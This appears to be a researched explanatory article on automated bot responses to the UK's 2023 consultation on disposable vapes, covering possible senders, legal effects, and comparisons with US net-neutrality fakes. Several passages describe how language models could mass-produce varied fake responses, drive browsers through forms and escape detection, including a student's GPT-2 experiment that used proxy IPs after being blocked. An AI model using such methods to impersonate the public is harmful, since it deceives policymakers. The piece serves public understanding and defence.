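A large language model is an AI system that writes and interprets text, like those behind chatbots. It can write a response to a consultation, but something else has to submit it. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used separate tools for writing and submitting in an experiment on American public consultations. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reports that he used a language system developed by OpenAI, a bot program and a proxy server, which makes messages appear to come from a different IP address. The bot program and proxy server were not AI.

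People also use AI to write genuine responses. *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?*, a blog post by Global Research, a consultancy that analyses submissions, says that more and more people use ChatGPT to organise their ideas and draft their text. The firm sees some benefit in this because it helps people who lack confidence in their writing. A response written by AI can therefore express a real person's view. Bots may also send responses that involve no AI.

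The flagged responses left every free-text box blank, so they contain no text that a language model could have written. A model would have been useful to the sender mainly for varying the responses. In 2023, it could have produced 90,000 differently worded objections from invented people, such as an ex-smoker in Hull who fears going back to cigarettes or a newsagent in Cardiff who expects to lose trade.

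Neither the availability nor the cost of AI explains the blank comments. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year when the consultation began. At OpenAI's developer prices for its cheaper models at the time, generating a 50-word comment for each of the 90,835 responses would have cost less than $100 in total. Anyone who had already connected a language model to the form would have had little reason not to use it for comments, unless they thought ticking boxes would be enough.

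Even written comments would not have proved that AI was involved, since some of the likely bots in *Attack of the bots* repeated stock sentences. More capable bots existed by the time of the consultation or soon afterwards. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* concerns a hangar fire that burned in November 2023, while the consultation was open. Bots gave sensible written answers in that study, which the researchers took as a sign that bots had become more sophisticated.

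A language model that controls a browser can also adapt to a form by reading each page, working out which questions apply to the person it is impersonating and correcting any answer that the form rejects. DHSC caught the flagged responses because their data did not fit the form, so they show no sign of this adaptation.

The demographic details that DHSC withheld would be weak evidence of AI even if they include invented ages and home regions, because an ordinary script can pick an age and a region at random from a list.

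### What can be said for the label

There is no evidence that AI helped to write the script, but the possibility that it did is the best argument for the label "AI bots". In autumn 2023, chatbots could already write short programs of this kind, and one could have guided someone with no programming experience through the whole process. Programmers had also been writing such scripts without AI for decades, so the script's existence doesn't make AI assistance more likely. Even if a chatbot did write it, "AI bots" would be misleading, because the program that filled in the forms would have been an ordinary one.

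AI might also have helped the sender get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. DHSC has not said whether the form had one. Maani and Gilmore mention CAPTCHAs among the tools that could make automated campaigns harder in future, which may mean the form had none.

A weaker defence is that many people now call any automation AI. Chappell's *What the bot?*, an article about fake responses to a survey on the future of Perth, Australia, describes bots as "automated programs powered by artificial intelligence". By that description every bot involves AI, so calling this one AI adds no information about it. Narrower definitions exclude simple scripts. The EU's AI Act, for example, is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

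DHSC grouped individuals' comments using software that relied on topic modelling, a statistical technique that textbooks usually class as machine learning. Under a broad definition of AI, this is the only documented use of AI in the consultation.

### What would settle the question

Server logs would be the most useful evidence of how the responses were submitted. Route Fifty's *Is the Public Outcry Coming From Your Constituents or Bots?* (2018) advises officials to examine timestamps, IP addresses and email domains, and to be suspicious when a vast number of comments share exactly the same browser and operating system versions. Full logs would also show whether each supposed respondent had loaded the pages of the form, as a browser does, or had only sent answers. If tens of thousands of submissions came without any page views, a simple script almost certainly sent them, and it is very unlikely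 that an AI system clicked through the form.

But the logs would not show who or what wrote the script, and DHSC may already have deleted them under its timetable for removing personal information.

A programmer who could read the sender's code would easily see whether it used a language model, because a program that uses one has to contact an AI company's service or run a model itself. It would be harder to tell whether a chatbot had written the code, unless the sender had kept the conversation.

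A confession would need checking, since people sometimes claim credit for other people's stunts. DHSC could ask the person for details it never published, such as when the main bursts arrived or which IP addresses they came from. That would work only if the department still had a record of those details.

### Why the distinction matters

The automated responses that DHSC caught in 2023 came, as far as anyone can tell, from a crude script, so its success is a very poor guide to how many AI-written responses it would catch. International Business Times UK ran a headline stating that AI bots sent most of the responses "But Officials Caught Them", which could reasonably lead a reader to conclude that the government's checks had withstood an attack by AI.

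Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the *Guardian* that AI makes fake responses "far harder to spot", as Bot Mutiny reported. Her warning is reasonable but applies to a different kind of attack from the one DHSC described.

The label "AI bots" could also lead officials to choose the wrong protection. Analysts at Global Research believe they can recognise ChatGPT's text by its formatting and frequent em dashes and quotation marks, though they expect this to become harder. Checking comments for these features would have caught none of the 90,835 responses, because none contained any text.

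Unlike ticked boxes, AI-written comments could also add a false theme to the topic modelling. Several thousand fake comments in which ex-smokers said they expected to start smoking again, for example, could have formed their own theme. Officials reviewed each theme using a sample of representative quotes, and they might have had no reason to doubt quotes that were plausible and differently worded.

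## Who might have sent them?

Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore wrote that the information DHSC gave them was not enough "to attribute source, intent or commercial sponsorship", according to Bot Mutiny. But they suspected a coordinated campaign and compared it with the tobacco industry's conduct in earlier consultations. In those consultations, however, the industry and its allies mostly recruited real people. The bots' answers also fit a seller or user of disposable vapes at least as well as they fit a cigarette company.

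### What the researchers inferred

Maani and Gilmore argued that the number of automated responses and their near-total agreement "suggest a coordinated campaign". They added that such a campaign would be consistent with the tobacco industry's past efforts to manipulate consultations through mass submissions. Maani told Bowthorpe that clinicians should be aware of the "sheer scale and coordination" of the opposition.

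The 90,833 responses answered only three questions and nearly all took the same side, so they almost certainly came from one person or a few people working together. But their number and uniformity don't show that an organisation was involved, because a script that repeats one message produces the same result whether a multinational or a student runs it.

The evidence linking the responses to the tobacco industry is weaker. A cigarette company might have sent them, but so might a vape wholesaler or a vaper frustrated with the government. The answers do little to show which is most likely, so the case against the tobacco industry rests mainly on its past behaviour.

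Bot Mutiny reported that Caroline Cerny, deputy chief executive of ASH, called the evidence "deeply concerning" and warned that "technological advances can be used to further commercial interests around health policy". She did not accuse any company of sending the responses. Nor did Maani when he told the *Guardian* that automated campaigns could let "a handful of powerful interests" pass for a popular movement.

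### The industry's record in consultations

Maani and Gilmore's main example was the UK's 2012 consultation on plain packaging, a policy of removing logos and brand colours from cigarette packs. Campaign responses made up 665,989 of the 668,433 replies (99.6%).

Forest, a smokers' rights group that receives tobacco industry funding, ran the Hands Off Our Packs campaign against plain packaging. A few days after the consultation on plain packaging closed, the Tobacco Manufacturers' Association announced that "half a million oppose plain packaging", although the health department had not yet released a count. A University of Bath blog post called the figure conjecture. Japan Tobacco International (JTI) also launched a £2 million campaign, mostly of newspaper advertisements, according to the University of Bath's *Plain packaging opposition in the UK*. Imperial Tobacco placed an advertisement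 that carried the logo of a trade magazine, *Asian Trader*, and disclosed Imperial's role in smaller type at the bottom.

Both sides campaigned, so the figure of 665,989 reflects more than the tobacco industry's efforts. The Department of Health's *Consultation on standardised packaging of tobacco products* describes strong views on each side and "widespread use of campaigns and petitions by a number of organisations". Cancer Research UK, which campaigned for plain packs, thanked its supporters in *Plain packs thanks for your support* (2012).

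A second consultation on plain packaging, in 2014, gives a clearer idea of how many responses opponents could generate. The trade magazine Convenience Store reported that Forest's campaign supplied 123,269 of the 137,711 responses, or about 90%. The Tobacco Retailers Alliance generated another 10,001 through a postcard campaign, and the Unite union sent 2,290 postcards about the risk to jobs.

In Australia, the tobacco and vaping industry has used vapers to submit its arguments. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports on a study of responses to the medicines regulator's proposed vaping reforms. Among submissions from individual e-cigarette users, 26% contained text from a template that the industry had supplied as part of an astroturfing campaign. Because the vapers responded as individuals, the industry did not have to declare a conflict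 of interest.

Researchers writing in InSight+ (2025), an Australian medical magazine, found that 406 of the 6,198 submissions to 13 consultations on vaping (6.6%) came from the tobacco or vaping industry or from people and organisations that had received money or other benefits from it. In Ireland, a vaping firm allegedly offered customers vouchers for responding to a consultation in 2023–24.

The industry also opposed the UK's 2023 proposals openly. In *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, Gilmore and her colleagues analysed 43 submissions from 33 organisations. Twelve were responses to the DHSC consultation, and the other 31 went to the parliamentary committee that examined the bill in 2024. Multinational tobacco companies and groups with known current links to them supplied 42% of the submissions. The companies had also threatened the government with legal action and lobbied policymakers,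 directly and through third parties.

But the tobacco companies did not repeat the big media campaign they had run against plain packaging. Gilmore and her colleagues suggested that such a campaign might have contradicted the companies' claims to be moving away from cigarettes, or that the policy was too popular to attack in public. The lack of a public campaign is not evidence that the industry used secret methods instead.

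### Recruiting people and inventing them

These campaigns generally involved real people. The shopkeepers who posted the Tobacco Retailers Alliance's cards and the vapers who pasted in the Australian template had chosen to take part, even if they knew little about the organisers. In 2023, by contrast, DHSC concluded that programs had submitted the responses, and there is no sign that real people had agreed to them.

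Inventing respondents is much riskier for a company than recruiting real ones with a template, which might embarrass it. A company that impersonated 90,000 members of the public could face a criminal investigation and lose any access it has to ministers. Campaigners also tend to advertise their numbers, as the Tobacco Manufacturers' Association did in 2012 before the official count was published, but no organisation is known to have claimed 90,000 supporters in 2023.

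In the closest case involving tobacco, Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* accuses Philip Morris of sending automatically generated responses to the European Commission, an accusation the company rejects.

A company can also end up with invented supporters without asking for them. If it pays an agency for each person who signs up, the agency earns more by making people up, as some contractors did for American broadband companies in a consultation on internet regulation. There is no evidence of such a deal in the 2023 case, but it would explain why the responses were so numerous and so crude, and it would make the case more like the industry's past efforts to recruit supporters.

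### What respondents with tobacco links said

Article 5.3 gives tobacco companies a reason to hide their involvement. UK governments still let the industry respond to consultations, but have become less willing to consider its views. According to Tobacco Tactics, the Scottish Government gave equal weight to every response to its 2022 consultation on vape advertising, including 24 from respondents with tobacco links. In 2023 DHSC disregarded the views of anyone who declared such a link. A company that responded openly could therefore expect no influence on the policy, but the same response would count if it seemed to come from an ordinary vaper.

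DHSC's compulsory question about links to the tobacco industry relied on honest answers. Gilmore and her colleagues had access to consultation responses from five organisations with current links to multinational tobacco companies. One of the five, a group that promotes less harmful alternatives to smoking, denied any link, even though it had received money directly from one of the companies. A sender willing to invent tens of thousands of people would probably have been willing to answer this question falsely too.

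According to UK government figures, the 307 respondents who did declare a link were less opposed to restricting disposable vapes than one might expect.

| Proposal | All valid respondents | Respondents who declared tobacco links |
|---|---|---|
| Never sell tobacco to people born from 2009 | 32.2% disagreed | 56% disagreed |
| Restrict vape flavours | 51% disagreed | 65% disagreed |
| Restrict disposable vapes | 79.6% agreed | 64% agreed |
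| Ban disposable vapes | 69% agreed | 54% agreed |

Respondents with tobacco links were more opposed to every proposal than respondents in general, but most still supported both restricting and banning disposable vapes. Some suggested banning disposables instead of regulating vape packaging. Others wanted only specialist or licensed shops to sell vapes.

These percentages are weak evidence of the largest companies' views, because a multinational counted as one respondent, just as a corner shop would. The big companies' statements were more hostile. JTI told DHSC that it disagreed with restrictions on disposables, and British American Tobacco (BAT) published a briefing against a ban. When the Scottish Government consulted on implementing the ban in spring 2024, BAT and Imperial Brands, the parent company of Imperial Tobacco, both opposed it. Support from 64% of the declared respondents therefore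 doesn't rule out the tobacco industry as the source of the automated responses, although it shows that people with tobacco links did not all want the same thing.

### Why only disposable vapes?

Cigarette companies had more to lose from the proposed generational ban, which would eventually end legal cigarette sales in the UK. All four multinationals in the Bath study opposed it, yet the bots apparently left the question about it blank. Among valid respondents, supporters of the ban led by at most about 8,700 people, so a tenth of the bots' responses would have been enough to reverse the result if they had opposed the ban.

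A company might still have concentrated on disposables because ministers had already promised to legislate on smoking, while the decision on disposables was officially open. But cigarette companies were still contesting the rest of the consultation. BAT complained to DHSC that the process was unfair, and Philip Morris's UK subsidiary called unsuccessfully for a judicial review, partly on the grounds that ministers had already made up their minds.

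The bots also seem to have skipped the questions on flavours, packaging and shop displays, which matter to any company that sells vapes. Someone defending the whole vaping trade would probably have answered those too, since a script can tick more boxes with no extra effort. The sender seems either to have cared about disposables in particular or to have picked one question and answered only that.

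#### Companies that depended on disposables

Restrictions on disposables could cost a firm that made or imported little else most of its UK sales, whereas a multinational tobacco company could still sell reusable vapes and cigarettes. Their interests differed on smoking too. In the Bath study, companies that sold only nicotine products and had no current links to cigarette multinationals either supported the generational ban or did not mention it. The bots' answers match that position, but they also match the position of anyone who cared only about disposables.

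In September 2023, a month before the consultation opened, the main trade body, the UK Vaping Industry Association (UKVIA), announced that it had ended its relationship with the four biggest tobacco companies and would refuse their money in future. But its members still included VPZ, a vape company that had received a loan from Philip Morris's UK subsidiary.

UKVIA publicly opposed the government's proposals. On the day the consultation closed, it issued a press release about research that it said showed adult vapers relied on flavours and disposables. It had every right to do this, and its opposition is not evidence that it did anything in secret.

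DHSC did not ask about links to the vaping industry, so there is no equivalent of the 64% figure for tobacco, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the valid respondents who opposed restrictions made or sold vapes. Vaping companies without tobacco links had less reason than cigarette companies to hide who they were, because DHSC was not required to disregard their views. However, a response sent openly counted only once, so a company that wanted to change the percentages still had a reason to cheat.

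### Other possible senders

A shop owner or small importer had an obvious motive and could easily have afforded the work, since the script needed little skill. A small business might also have worried less than a multinational about being traced. A sender of this kind would explain both the narrow focus on disposables and the lack of sophistication.

An individual vaper fits the evidence about as well as a company does. Someone who feared going back to cigarettes might have felt strongly enough to send the same answer thousands of times. One person acting alone would also have had good reason to keep quiet afterwards, whereas a company would have had to rely on any employees or contractors who knew to stay silent.

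The bots outnumbered valid respondents by more than three to one, but this was not necessarily an amateur's mistake, because the sender probably did not know how many other people had replied. The plain packaging consultations had attracted 137,711 and 668,433 responses, so someone who remembered them could have expected 90,000 more to blend in.

A prankster seems less likely. Someone who just wanted to embarrass the government might have targeted the smokefree generation proposal, the centrepiece of its plans, or sent random answers to every question. The flagged responses instead took one side of a live dispute and said the supposed respondents had heard about the consultation on social media, which looks like an attempt to pass as ordinary vapers. Still, a prankster could have chosen the answers without much thought and used a script to submit them.

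The least plausible explanation is that someone who supported restrictions sent the responses to make opponents look dishonest. The crude method fits, because the plan would work only if officials noticed the bots. But the public would also have to learn which side the responses supported, and that took nearly three years. If officials had missed the bots, the sender would have given the other side a huge majority.

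A security researcher might have sent the responses to test the form, but would normally have told DHSC or published the result, and no account of such a test is public.

### What could identify the sender

The records that DHSC withheld are the obvious place to start, if they still exist. An IP address from a vape company's office would be strong evidence against someone there. Investigators would learn little from a rented server's address until they found out who had paid for the server. Internet providers can often match an address to a customer, but the UK government can require them to keep connection records for up to 12 months only. Investigators who started today might find nothing to match, even if DHSC has kept the addresses.

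Email addresses could show whether the respondents were real. If the flagged responses included working addresses, officials could have asked a few hundred of the owners whether they had taken part. If most said no, and those people had all shopped at the same online vape store, that would suggest somebody had misused its customer list. Owners who remembered signing up through a campaign would point to a recruitment drive, and DHSC would have discarded the views of real people. If the addresses were random strings of letters, they would show only that the sender had invented them.

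The timing would be less useful. Even if a burst of responses came an hour after a trade body's appeal, individual vapers or pranksters who saw the appeal could have sent them. A full response submitted in an organisation's name from the bots' IP addresses would be stronger evidence.

Payment records may outlast technical records. UK companies generally have to keep financial records for six years, so if a company hired an agency or a freelance programmer in late 2023, the invoice should still exist. It would come to light only if someone with the power to demand documents looked for it or an insider came forward.

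No police or regulatory investigation into the sender is publicly known. Gilmore and her colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the suspected bot responses "warrant scrutiny", and the 2026 study examined their content but could not trace them. In the comments that Bot Mutiny quotes, DHSC's spokesperson said the department had removed the fake responses and would remain alert to interference, but did not mention trying to find out who was responsible.

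The tobacco and vaping industry is not known to have responded publicly to the study either. Bot Mutiny's report includes reactions from ASH, Demos and DHSC, but none from a company or trade body. The study did not accuse any particular company, so none had an obvious need to reply.

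## Could the automated responses have stopped the ban on disposable vapes?

The automated responses probably could not have stopped the ban on their own, because UK ministers can lawfully decide against the majority of responses to a consultation. If DHSC had missed them, ministers would have had to defend a ban that about four in five respondents seemed to oppose, when they themselves called the case "finely balanced". That could have delayed or weakened the ban. But DHSC removed the flagged responses before ministers used the figures, and the ban took effect across the UK on 1 June 2025.

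### What ministers must do with the answers

English law contains no general duty to consult. A public body must consult if a statute requires it, if it has promised to, or if it has done so consistently enough that people can reasonably expect it. Black's claim that consultation is compulsory for governments that want to avoid legal challenges is therefore slightly too broad as a statement of the law, though it is sound practical advice.

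Once a public body consults, it must do so fairly, even if it had no duty to consult. Courts judge fairness by the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 High Court case about school closures in Brent, London, and endorsed by the Supreme Court in 2014. They require a public body to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides.

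"Conscientiously" means that ministers have to give the responses genuine thought, usually with the help of a summary by officials. They can still go ahead with a measure that 80% of respondents oppose, as long as they have considered the responses and have reasons for their decision. They fail to comply if they never look at the responses, even if their decision matches the majority view.

Under the government's own Consultation Principles, which cover similar topics, departments should also state how many responses they received and explain how these informed the policy. The principles are guidance and have no legal force.

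### How closely ministers followed the results

The 2023 consultation is a good test of this because ministers went against the most popular answer on several questions. The results below come from the UK government response of January 2024 and exclude the flagged responses.

| Question | Result | What the government decided |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict vape flavours? | 47% agreed, 51% disagreed | Take powers to restrict them |
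| Would higher prices reduce youth vaping? | 42.2% said yes, 50.4% said no | "Strong case" for making vapes less affordable |
| Fine for selling tobacco to a child? | 44% chose £200, 17.8% chose £100 | £100 |
| Ban disposable vapes? | 69% agreed, 26.2% disagreed | Ban them |

On flavours, ministers went against the majority and described the result oddly. They wrote that the feedback "shows support for policies to regulate vape flavours", although more respondents had disagreed than agreed. They may have been thinking of the follow-up questions about how to restrict flavours, which even opponents answered. Still, taking a power to restrict flavours is a smaller step than using it, and the government promised to consult again before restricting any flavour.

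The government went further on prices. Its autumn 2024 Budget set a duty of £2.20 per 10ml of vaping liquid from October 2026, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament. Respondents wanted tougher fines than the government chose. Ministers settled on £100 because it was close to existing penalties for similar offences.

DHSC also disregarded the 307 respondents with declared tobacco links when it settled the policy, although it kept them in the percentages. Removing them from the percentages would have made almost no difference. For example, opposition to flavour restrictions would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points if all 307 had answered that question. But the exclusion shows that officials did not give every response equal weight.

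None of this proves that ministers would have ignored the bots' result, because a majority of 51% to 47% is much easier to overrule than one of 81% to 18%.

### How the ban became law

The ban on disposable vapes and the Tobacco and Vapes Act are separate measures, although both followed the same consultation. In its January 2024 response, the UK government said it would put the smoking age and the powers over flavours, packaging and displays into a bill. It said it intended "separately" to ban disposable vapes, as did the Scottish and Welsh governments. Leadsom (2024), then a health minister, drew the same distinction in a statement to Parliament on the day the response was published.

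Ministers could impose the ban without a new act because section 140 of the Environmental Protection Act 1990 already allowed them to prohibit polluting articles by regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but not normally amend. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Environmental Protection (Single Use Vapes) (England) Regulations 2024*, a draft by the UK's environment department, gives the purpose as preventing pollution and harm to animal health. The legal case for the ban therefore depended on litter and batteries, not on whether the public wanted it.

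Section 140 also required ministers to publish a notice in the London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, and consider the responses. That notice, *Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024), appeared in March 2024 and proposed starting the ban on 1 April 2025. The preamble to *The Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024) records that the minister considered the responses to the notice. Opponents of the ban therefore had a second chance to object, whatever had happened to the first set of responses.

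Scotland's second round drew far fewer responses than the first but had more visible effects. The Scottish Government's *Draft Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (Scotland) Regulations 2024 consultation* reports that 86 people and organisations replied in two weeks. Nineteen opposed the policy, including 11 with tobacco links. Some respondents warned that manufacturers would sell nominally reusable vapes whose heating coil, the part that burns out, could not be replaced. In response, the Scottish Government changed its definition so that users must be able to buy and fit a new coil. It also gave enforcement officers the power to make test purchases. The 90,835 responses submitted without any explanation could hardly have led to changes like these.

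The first attempt to pass the ban in England failed because of the general election called in May 2024. The first Tobacco and Vapes Bill fell at the same time. After the election, the new Labour government revived both.

| | Ban on disposable vapes | Tobacco and Vapes Act |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate regulations in each UK nation | One act of Parliament |
| First version | Draft for England, March 2024 | Bill, debated in the Commons on 16 April 2024 |
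| Second version | Draft for England, 23 October 2024 | Bill, 5 November 2024 |
| Parliament's final step | 20 November 2024 (England) | Royal Assent, 29 April 2026 |
| Effect on disposables | Banned from 1 June 2025 | No separate ban |

Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland made their own regulations. The Welsh deputy first minister signed off the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (Wales) Regulations 2024* on 19 November 2024. Scotland had planned to start its ban on 1 April 2025, according to NetRegs' *The Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (Scotland) Regulations 2024*, but moved the date to 1 June. Northern Ireland also dropped an April start date to match the other nations, according to the BBC's *Single-use vape ban pushed back by two months*.

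*Single-use vapes now banned in Northern Ireland* (2025), a notice for businesses, confirms that all four bans took effect on 1 June 2025. Tughans' *NI enforces vape ban* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says that supplying a disposable vape did not become an offence in Northern Ireland until 29 July, under amended regulations.

The Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law on 29 April 2026 (UK government, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026), almost 11 months after the ban took effect. The Act's long title, as reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* (2026), covers the generational tobacco ban, shop licensing, product rules and advertising, but not a ban on disposables. The Act also gives the government powers over flavours, according to the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Creating a smokefree generation* (2026).

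Some press reports merged the two measures. The *Mirror* report that Black quotes calls the exercise a consultation "for the Tobacco and Vapes Act", and Bowthorpe's headline calls it the "smoking bill consultation". These descriptions are partly right, because most of the questions concerned measures that ended up in the bill, but the question the bots are known to have targeted, on disposables, did not. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* had already listed disposables among the consultation topics that were outside the bill. Readers who rely on the press reports could easily conclude that the bots threatened the generational smoking ban, or that disposables became illegal only in 2026.

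### What undetected bots could have changed

Ministers and MPs used the consultation's percentages to argue for the ban. Defra's draft memorandum cited the 79.6% and 69% results and said the government was proceeding "given the wide support". In October 2024 the UK government's *Government crackdown on single-use vapes* cited the 69% result as evidence that "the public is in favour". Caroline Johnson, a Conservative MP who had proposed a ban of her own in February 2023, told the Commons that the consultation showed 70% of the public supported the measures. These percentages describe the consultation's respondents, not the public as a whole.

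If DHSC had counted the automated responses, ministers could not have made these claims about restrictions. They would have had to publish a result showing overwhelming opposition and explain why they disagreed with it. Newspapers would probably have reported the result as a public rejection of the policy. We can only guess how much ministers would have minded.

The effect could have been largest in Northern Ireland, where the government relied heavily on local results. In 4NI's *Ban on single use vapes coming to Northern Ireland*, the minister says that 90.4% of individual respondents there supported restrictions and 84.9% supported a ban. Only 1,221 individuals from Northern Ireland gave valid responses, so about 1,000 fake ones, little more than 1% of the number the bots sent, would have been enough to reverse the result on restrictions. But the fake responses would have had to give Northern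 Ireland as their place of residence, and DHSC has not disclosed what place they gave, if any.

#### Ammunition for opponents

The ban had few opponents in Parliament. According to the House of Commons' *Environmental Protection* (2024), the record of the debate on 13 November 2024, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both supported the regulations and MPs approved them without a vote. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat speakers also backed them in a Lords committee the same day. Nobody mentioned the automated responses in either debate.

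The main critic in the Commons was Christopher Chope, a Conservative MP who said British American Tobacco had briefed him. He argued that the ban would drive 29% of vapers back to smoking. The government's impact assessment did not support this, because its figures also included people who would switch to other products, such as nicotine patches. Chope also complained that ministers were misusing Article 5.3 to avoid meeting tobacco companies. Mary Glindon, a Labour MP, warned of a larger black market and argued for better enforcement of the existing rules instead.

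Either of them could have quoted a figure of 81% opposition more easily than an impact assessment, and it would have made the objections of a few MPs look like the view of most of the country. But it is very unlikely to have defeated the regulations, because all three main parties were in favour. It might have mattered more in the weeks before January 2024, when ministers were still deciding and companies could have cited it in private lobbying.

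#### A challenge in court

Opponents could also have sought a judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. They might have argued that ministers could not have considered the responses conscientiously if they imposed a ban against 81% opposition. That argument would probably have failed if ministers had given their reasons, since the Gunning principles do not require them to follow the majority. The threat of a case could still have made officials more cautious, and preparing a defence would have taken time.

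DHSC also took some legal risk by excluding the responses. If thousands of them had come from real people, those people could have argued that ministers had failed to consider their answers. No such claim is known, and one brought now would be very late, because claimants normally have to apply within three months of a decision.

#### Delay

The bots could most plausibly have affected the ban by delaying it. If officials had found the fraud late, or had been unable to separate real responses from fake ones, they might have had to run the consultation again. Another eight weeks of consultation and a similar period of analysis would have pushed the decision from January 2024 to about May, when the election was called. The incoming government would then have had no finished draft of the ban to revive.

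The 2012 consultation on plain cigarette packaging is a partial precedent. Nearly two-thirds of the campaign responses opposed the policy, and in July 2013 ministers put off a decision. They said they wanted to see evidence from Australia, which had just introduced plain packaging, so the responses may not have caused the delay. Parliament approved the policy in 2015, which shows that a government can postpone a tobacco measure after a hostile consultation and still adopt it later.

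A delay in England could have caused problems elsewhere in the UK. Under the UK Internal Market Act 2020, goods that are legal to sell in one nation can generally be sold in the others. The Local Government Association explains that a ban in Scotland alone might therefore not have applied to vapes coming from England. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that this became less of a concern once the UK government also promised a ban. In January 2023, nine months before the consultation opened, the Scottish Government announced that it intended to ban disposables, according to Tobacco Tactics' *E-cigarettes*. Without a ban in England, it might have needed an exemption from the 2020 Act.

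The ban was delayed by two months, from April to June 2025, because the first draft for England ran out of time before the election and the other nations then settled on a common date. The automated responses played no part in the delay.

### Was it a "failed bid to stop the ban"?

The headline in International Business Times UK is right that the ban went ahead and that officials had excluded the responses. Calling the responses a "bid to stop" the ban is harder to justify, because the sender's intent is unknown and the responses are known only to have opposed restrictions in general. Someone who submits 90,000 false answers on one side presumably wants to change the result, but the sender may have hoped for milder rules, or just for a higher count of opposing responses.

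"Failed" also suggests that the ban survived because officials caught the bots. Catching them protected the consultation's result, but the ban had other support: an environmental case that did not depend on public opinion, agreement between the main parties, and a Scottish Government that had already declared its intention. A more accurate headline would have said that bots tried to skew a consultation on disposable vapes and that officials excluded their responses before the government decided on a ban.

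## Has this happened in other government consultations?

People have faked responses to government consultations before, and on a far larger scale. An American regulator received nearly 18 million fake comments in a single consultation in 2017. That doesn't contradict Maani and Gilmore, who wrote only that the UK case "appears to be the first documented instance" in formal public health policy. The University of Bath dropped the "appears" in its press release and said the study provided "the first documented evidence" of large-scale automated interference in a public health consultation. The university's claim is hardest to reconcile with a 2019 experiment in which a student's program submitted most of the comments on a change to American health insurance.

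### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, invited comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021, after an investigation of more than three years, the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) wrote for the Associated Press.

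Almost half of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, ran the $4.2 million campaign, Common Dreams (2021) reported. The industry hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect consumers' details, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses instead. They produced 8.5 million, or about one for every 50 cents spent on the campaign. One was in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier, according to the opening of the Attorney General's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

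Most of the other fake comments supported net neutrality. One college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The UK's 90,835 flagged responses equal just over 1% of that number.

Researchers noticed many of the fakes years before the Attorney General reported, because the senders had varied their text mechanically. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* gives an example based on one campaign of 1.3 million comments. A sentence has eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly" or "I'd like to", which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Anyone who compares a few hundred of these can see the pattern.

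But reading the comments gave a misleading picture of who had cheated. Before the Attorney General's report came out, Weiss described the fakes as overwhelmingly in favour of repeal and put the total number of comments supporting net neutrality at about 5 million. The Attorney General, whose office had legal powers to demand companies' records, later counted more than 9 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, so the earlier figures must have been badly wrong.

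The findings came too late to affect the decision, because the FCC had voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. Fortune (2018) reported that a year after the vote Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who dissented from the FCC's handling of the matter, accused the agency of hiding what it knew about fraud. Three of the marketing companies eventually paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. DHSC did better than the FCC in one respect, because it removed the flagged responses before ministers decided and published how many there were.

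### A bot in a Medicaid consultation, 2019

Weiss wanted to know whether a federal website would accept large numbers of comments from a bot, and whether people could tell them from real ones. He chose a federal consultation on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. The public had a month to comment.

Weiss started with 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar plans in 17 other states, and changed the place names to ones in Idaho. He used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which generated 179,034 new comments. He read about 2,000 of these and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. Some described experiences that had never happened, such as 35 years as a social worker.

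For four days in late October 2019, a program on Weiss's laptop repeatedly opened the consultation page in a browser, submitted a comment and waited for a random time. The website stopped accepting connections from the laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the other 104 through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The site accepted all 1,001, which made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. Weiss put the cost at under $100.

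DHSC's main test, which looked for violations of the survey flow, would probably have missed this bot because the form was little more than a text box. Checking IP addresses would have identified most of the comments, since 90% came from one laptop.

Weiss then showed a sample of comments to 108 online workers who had passed a test with easier examples. Each saw 20 comments, drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by people, and had to say which ones the bot had written. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They recognised only 31% of the bot's comments.

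They also mistook a third of the real comments for a bot's. Typing errors, capital letters and leftover text from a campaign template, such as "[Insert Comment Here]", counted against the writers. An official who judges comments by how they read could therefore discard many honest ones, including those of people who don't write well.

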